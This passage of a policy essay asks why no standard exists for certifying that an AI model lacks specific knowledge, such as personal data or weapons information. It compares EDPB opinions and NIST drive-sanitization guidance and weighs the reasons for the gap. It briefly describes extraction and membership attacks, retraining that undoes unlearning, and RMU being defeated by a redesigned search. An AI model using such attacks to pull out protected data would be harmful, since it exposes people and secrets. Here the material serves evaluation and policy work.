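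The answer, in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), is no. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both unlikely enough to be "insignificant" for every person whose data went into it:

- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model
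- someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, deliberately or by accident.

National authorities have to judge this against "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. This phrase from the GDPR serves as a threat model, covering the cost and time of an attack, the available technology, any other information an attacker could get, and the possibility that the model reaches people who were not meant to have it. An authority may therefore expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anyone can download.

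The assessment also has to consider direct access to the model. This matters for a model like the filtered marrow model, which has its original weights and a program that blocks certain answers. The board points out that such measures may make it harder to get personal data by questioning the model without making it harder to extract the data from the model itself.

The opinion lists evidence that a developer could offer:

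- **Design:** how the developer chose its sources, filtered out personal data, and limited the influence of individual records during training.
- **Analysis:** audits and code reviews that check whether the developer built the model as planned.
- **Testing:** how many attacks the developer tried, how often and how well. Examples include trying to make the model recite its training data or reveal whether a person's record was in it.
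- **Documentation:** the threat model, the test results, who ran the tests and how, and the ratio of training data to weights.

No item on the list is conclusive, and developers may use other approaches. Every certifier should adopt the board's warning in paragraph 55 that withstanding widely known, state-of-the-art attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to ...". RMU, for example, withstood one automated text search but not a redesigned version of it. The board's open-ended list of example attacks doesn't include retraining the model, which has undone many unlearning methods.

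The opinion is still far from a certification standard, because it lacks a numerical threshold, a procedure and a certifier. "Insignificant" could mean many things. Suppose a model's training data covers ten million people, and each has a one in a million chance of exposure. The risk to any one person seems insignificant, but about ten people would be exposed. One authority could accept this and another could reject it under the same opinion.

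The opinion also doesn't specify which tests to run, how often the testers must find planted facts, or what reference model to use. The developer gathers its evidence, and a national authority assesses it case by case. Nobody issues a certificate in advance. If the authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A certificate of absence should also count doubt against the developer by default.

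### What has changed since 2024

On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to update an opinion from 2014. Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Under the draft, the likelihood of identifying someone must still be "insignificant", which need not mean zero.

One addition is close to the reference-model comparison. Suppose a model generates the claim that a particular resident of Nether Wickle has hay fever. An examiner could compare it with a model trained on the same data without her records. If both models are equally likely to generate the claim, they are generalising from other people's data. If only the original model generates it, her records are still affecting its output. Training a second large model to check one person's records would be prohibitively expensive, but the draft also allows the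 examiner to trace how the claim arose or show that it could have come from general knowledge.

The draft also considers attackers who get a right answer without knowing it. In one example, someone tries to work out the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets only one right with any confidence, but can't tell which one. The board doesn't count this as a successful attack. By that reasoning, a model that names the marrow's weight once in 128 answers has revealed little to an attacker who can't pick out the right one. This would be a risky rule for a weapons laboratory, because an attacker with 128 candidate measurements might be able to test them.

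Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under the draft, anonymity also depends on who holds the data, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. A certificate of absence needs the same qualification, because a model can be safe with one group of users and unsafe with another. The board's list of those who might try to identify someone includes neighbours, colleagues, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, so a privacy regulator may sometimes have to consider the same attackers as a weapons laboratory does.

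Anonymous data can also become personal again if the likelihood of identification stops being insignificant. The board expects identification to become easier over time, partly because AI agents will make attacks quicker and cheaper, and it recommends periodic reassessment. In separate draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) notes that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training.

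### Why wiping a drive can be certified

Organisations already routinely certify that storage devices no longer hold data. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) explains how to remove data from drives and other media before reusing or discarding them. The previous edition, by Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues (2014), included a sample "Certificate of Sanitization" form.

The current edition defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, so every claim depends on a kind of attacker. The public draft that NIST issued in July 2025 describes three methods:

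- Clearing a drive protects against simple attempts to recover data through the drive's ordinary connection.
- Purging protects against state-of-the-art laboratory techniques and may leave the drive usable.
- Destroying gives the same protection but leaves nothing that can store data again.

After clearing a drive or purging it with software, staff can usually verify the work by checking that the tool finished without errors. Under the draft, they have to sample the contents only if their organisation requires it. Someone then has to decide whether the method suited the device and the data. A shredder can run without errors and still produce pieces that are too large. A drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage may let its user reach only 900, so overwriting those 900 could leave data in the rest.

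This works because the data is in a physical place, even if the user can't always reach it. Engineers can establish in a laboratory that a command erases all the data on one type of drive, and expect it to work on other drives of that type. The user still has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command properly. Unlearning results don't carry over in the same way. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that a method can work well on one kind of data and fail on another.

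Most entries on a wiping certificate would be easy to adapt for a model:

| Wiping certificate | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model and serial number | Fingerprint of the weight file |
| Sanitization method and technique | Unlearning method and settings |
| Tool and version | Code and version |
| How staff verified the result | No agreed method |
| Name, position and signature | Name, position and signature |

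If staff can't remove the target data on its own, the draft allows them to wipe everything a user has stored on the device. A laboratory can therefore already wipe a drive that held a copy of a model and certify that the copy is gone. To certify the removal of one body of knowledge from inside a model in the same way, it would need to know which weights hold that knowledge. Selective gradient masking comes closest to making those weights identifiable, by reserving some weights for hazardous text before training begins.

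### Reasons with published evidence

Published sources document three of the problems that likely explain the lack of a standard: no agreed definition, immature measurement methods and slow drafting. They do not show that any of these problems stopped a committee from writing one.

Xue and colleagues document the lack of an agreed definition of successful unlearning. This makes a single standard difficult to write, but separate standards could use different definitions. A privacy standard could certify that a person's data has no remaining influence on the model, and a security standard could certify that attackers can't obtain specified knowledge from it.

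Measurement methods are still immature, which is a more serious obstacle. When NIST released its benchmark draft, it wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". The following month, an international network of government bodies (NAAIMES), with members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published a list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary. The network's best-practice document, published in July (NAAIMES, 2026), leaves out red-teaming and assessments by subject experts, both of which a certificate of absence would depend on heavily.

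A committee can't sensibly set a pass mark for a test if nobody knows how often the test finds hidden knowledge. In published trials, auditors have often missed planted secrets. Immature measurement methods are probably the most important reason no standard exists, because they would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on what it means for a network to lack knowledge.

Drafting is also slow compared with research on attacks. Attackers defeated RMU in the year it came out. Work on ISO/IEC 27091, the AI privacy standard, began in February 2023, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025), and the standard reached formal approval almost three and a half years later. IEEE's practice for federated training took about three years from project approval to publication. Europe is adopting a 2023 international standard for managing AI, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives January 2028 as the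 expected publication date.

Slow drafting is a good reason to leave a list of attacks out of a standard, but a committee could still write a standard that requires adaptive testing with controls and lets testers choose the attacks. NIST did something similar for storage media in 2025, when it removed most of the technical instructions from its guidelines and referred readers to an IEEE standard, specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA), or a standard approved by their own organisation. Official guidance can also appear quickly. The EDPB adopted its 2024 opinion less than four months after the Irish request.

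### Reasons that are only inferred

The other likely reasons are secrecy, a shortage of customers, the risk to whoever signs the certificate, and the option of restricting access to the model instead of certifying it. The evidence for all four is indirect.

Secrecy makes a standard harder to develop, because a public committee can't try out its procedure on real weapons data or publish the test questions. But the committee can publish the procedure and keep the test content secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme for evaluating models on blind datasets, which shows that an official test need not reveal its data to the developer. A committee could also develop its procedure on harmless planted facts. For classified knowledge, the NSA could write the standard, as it already writes specifications for wiping storage media.

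There may also be too few customers. The public reports of training models on classified data describe only plans, and the few organisations that need a certificate may prefer to settle the matter privately. NIST has plenty of other work that it has been asked to do, such as creating technical standards for high-security AI data centres and helping federal agencies to run their own AI evaluations (NIST, 2026). This explanation is much less convincing for personal data, since any company that can show its model is anonymous escapes a good deal of European regulation. Those companies would have strong reasons to want a standard and to want it to be easy to meet.

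Certifying that a model lacks specific knowledge is much riskier for the signatory than certifying that a drive has been wiped. The signatory of a wiping certificate vouches mainly for what was done to the drive, while the signatory of a certificate of absence promises that nobody will manage to extract the knowledge, perhaps for years. An official who approves a model that later leaks a weapon design could lose their career, but one who refuses to release a clean model may face no consequences, so the safest choice is never to sign. A standard could reduce this problem by protecting officials who follow it, but somebody would have to be willing to offer that protection.

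Keeping a model restricted is usually cheaper than trying to prove that it lacks specific knowledge. NIST's July 2025 draft applies the same reasoning to storage devices, noting that destroying a device may be the simplest and cheapest option if nobody plans to reuse it. A laboratory with a model trained on secrets can leave it on the classified network for people with clearances, and start again for everyone else from a copy that was never trained on them. For classified data, this may explain the lack of a standard better than any technical difficulty. Restriction doesn't help a company whose public chatbot contains personal data, or a developer that wants to publish its model's weights.

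### Would it be better to wait?

The arguments for and against writing a standard now are also inferences, drawn mainly from experience with other standards. The main argument for waiting is that a bad standard would give false assurance. Many organisations used to erase hard drives by overwriting them several times, in some cases 39 times, under procedures such as the US Department of Defense's. NIST's draft now advises against this because it provides very little protection. The draft also warns that people who kept overwriting after moving to flash memory may have exposed their data. Flash devices have spare storage that ordinary overwriting can't reach, so these people could have followed a familiar procedure exactly and still left secrets on the device.

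Developers would adjust their models to pass the test, so a standard for unlearning could go out of date much faster than one for erasing storage devices, which don't change in response to testing. People would also rely on an official certificate more than on a researcher's benchmark score, so a mistaken certificate would do more harm.

The reply is that people already make these decisions, and they make them worse without written criteria. The three weapons laboratories, for example, already exchange weights under a memorandum of understanding. The Irish authority pointed out to the EDPB that Europe's national authorities had no common position on AI models and personal data. Under unwritten criteria, two officials can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and outsiders can't tell which one made a mistake. MLCommons argues more generally that standards give people a shared language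 and set a minimum for acceptable practice. The history of overwriting also supports this reply, because a written procedure gave NIST something specific to correct.

The danger of false assurance is a good reason not to set a pass mark, but a weak reason to have no standard at all. A standards body could begin by specifying what testers must report: the threat model, the attack budget, the results from a reference model, and the share of planted facts that the testers found. It could also define failure, which is much easier than defining a pass because one successful attack is enough to fail a model if the controls rule out guessing and information injection. The EDPB's list of evidence is a start, but it doesn't include a detection rate. Without one, nobody can tell whether testers found nothing because the model lacks the knowledge or because they tested it poorly.

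Even this modest standard could mislead customers. If a company advertised its model as "tested to" the standard, they might think the model had passed. The standards body would have to require every report to state the detection rate and the remaining doubt on its first page, and forbid companies from quoting the result without them.
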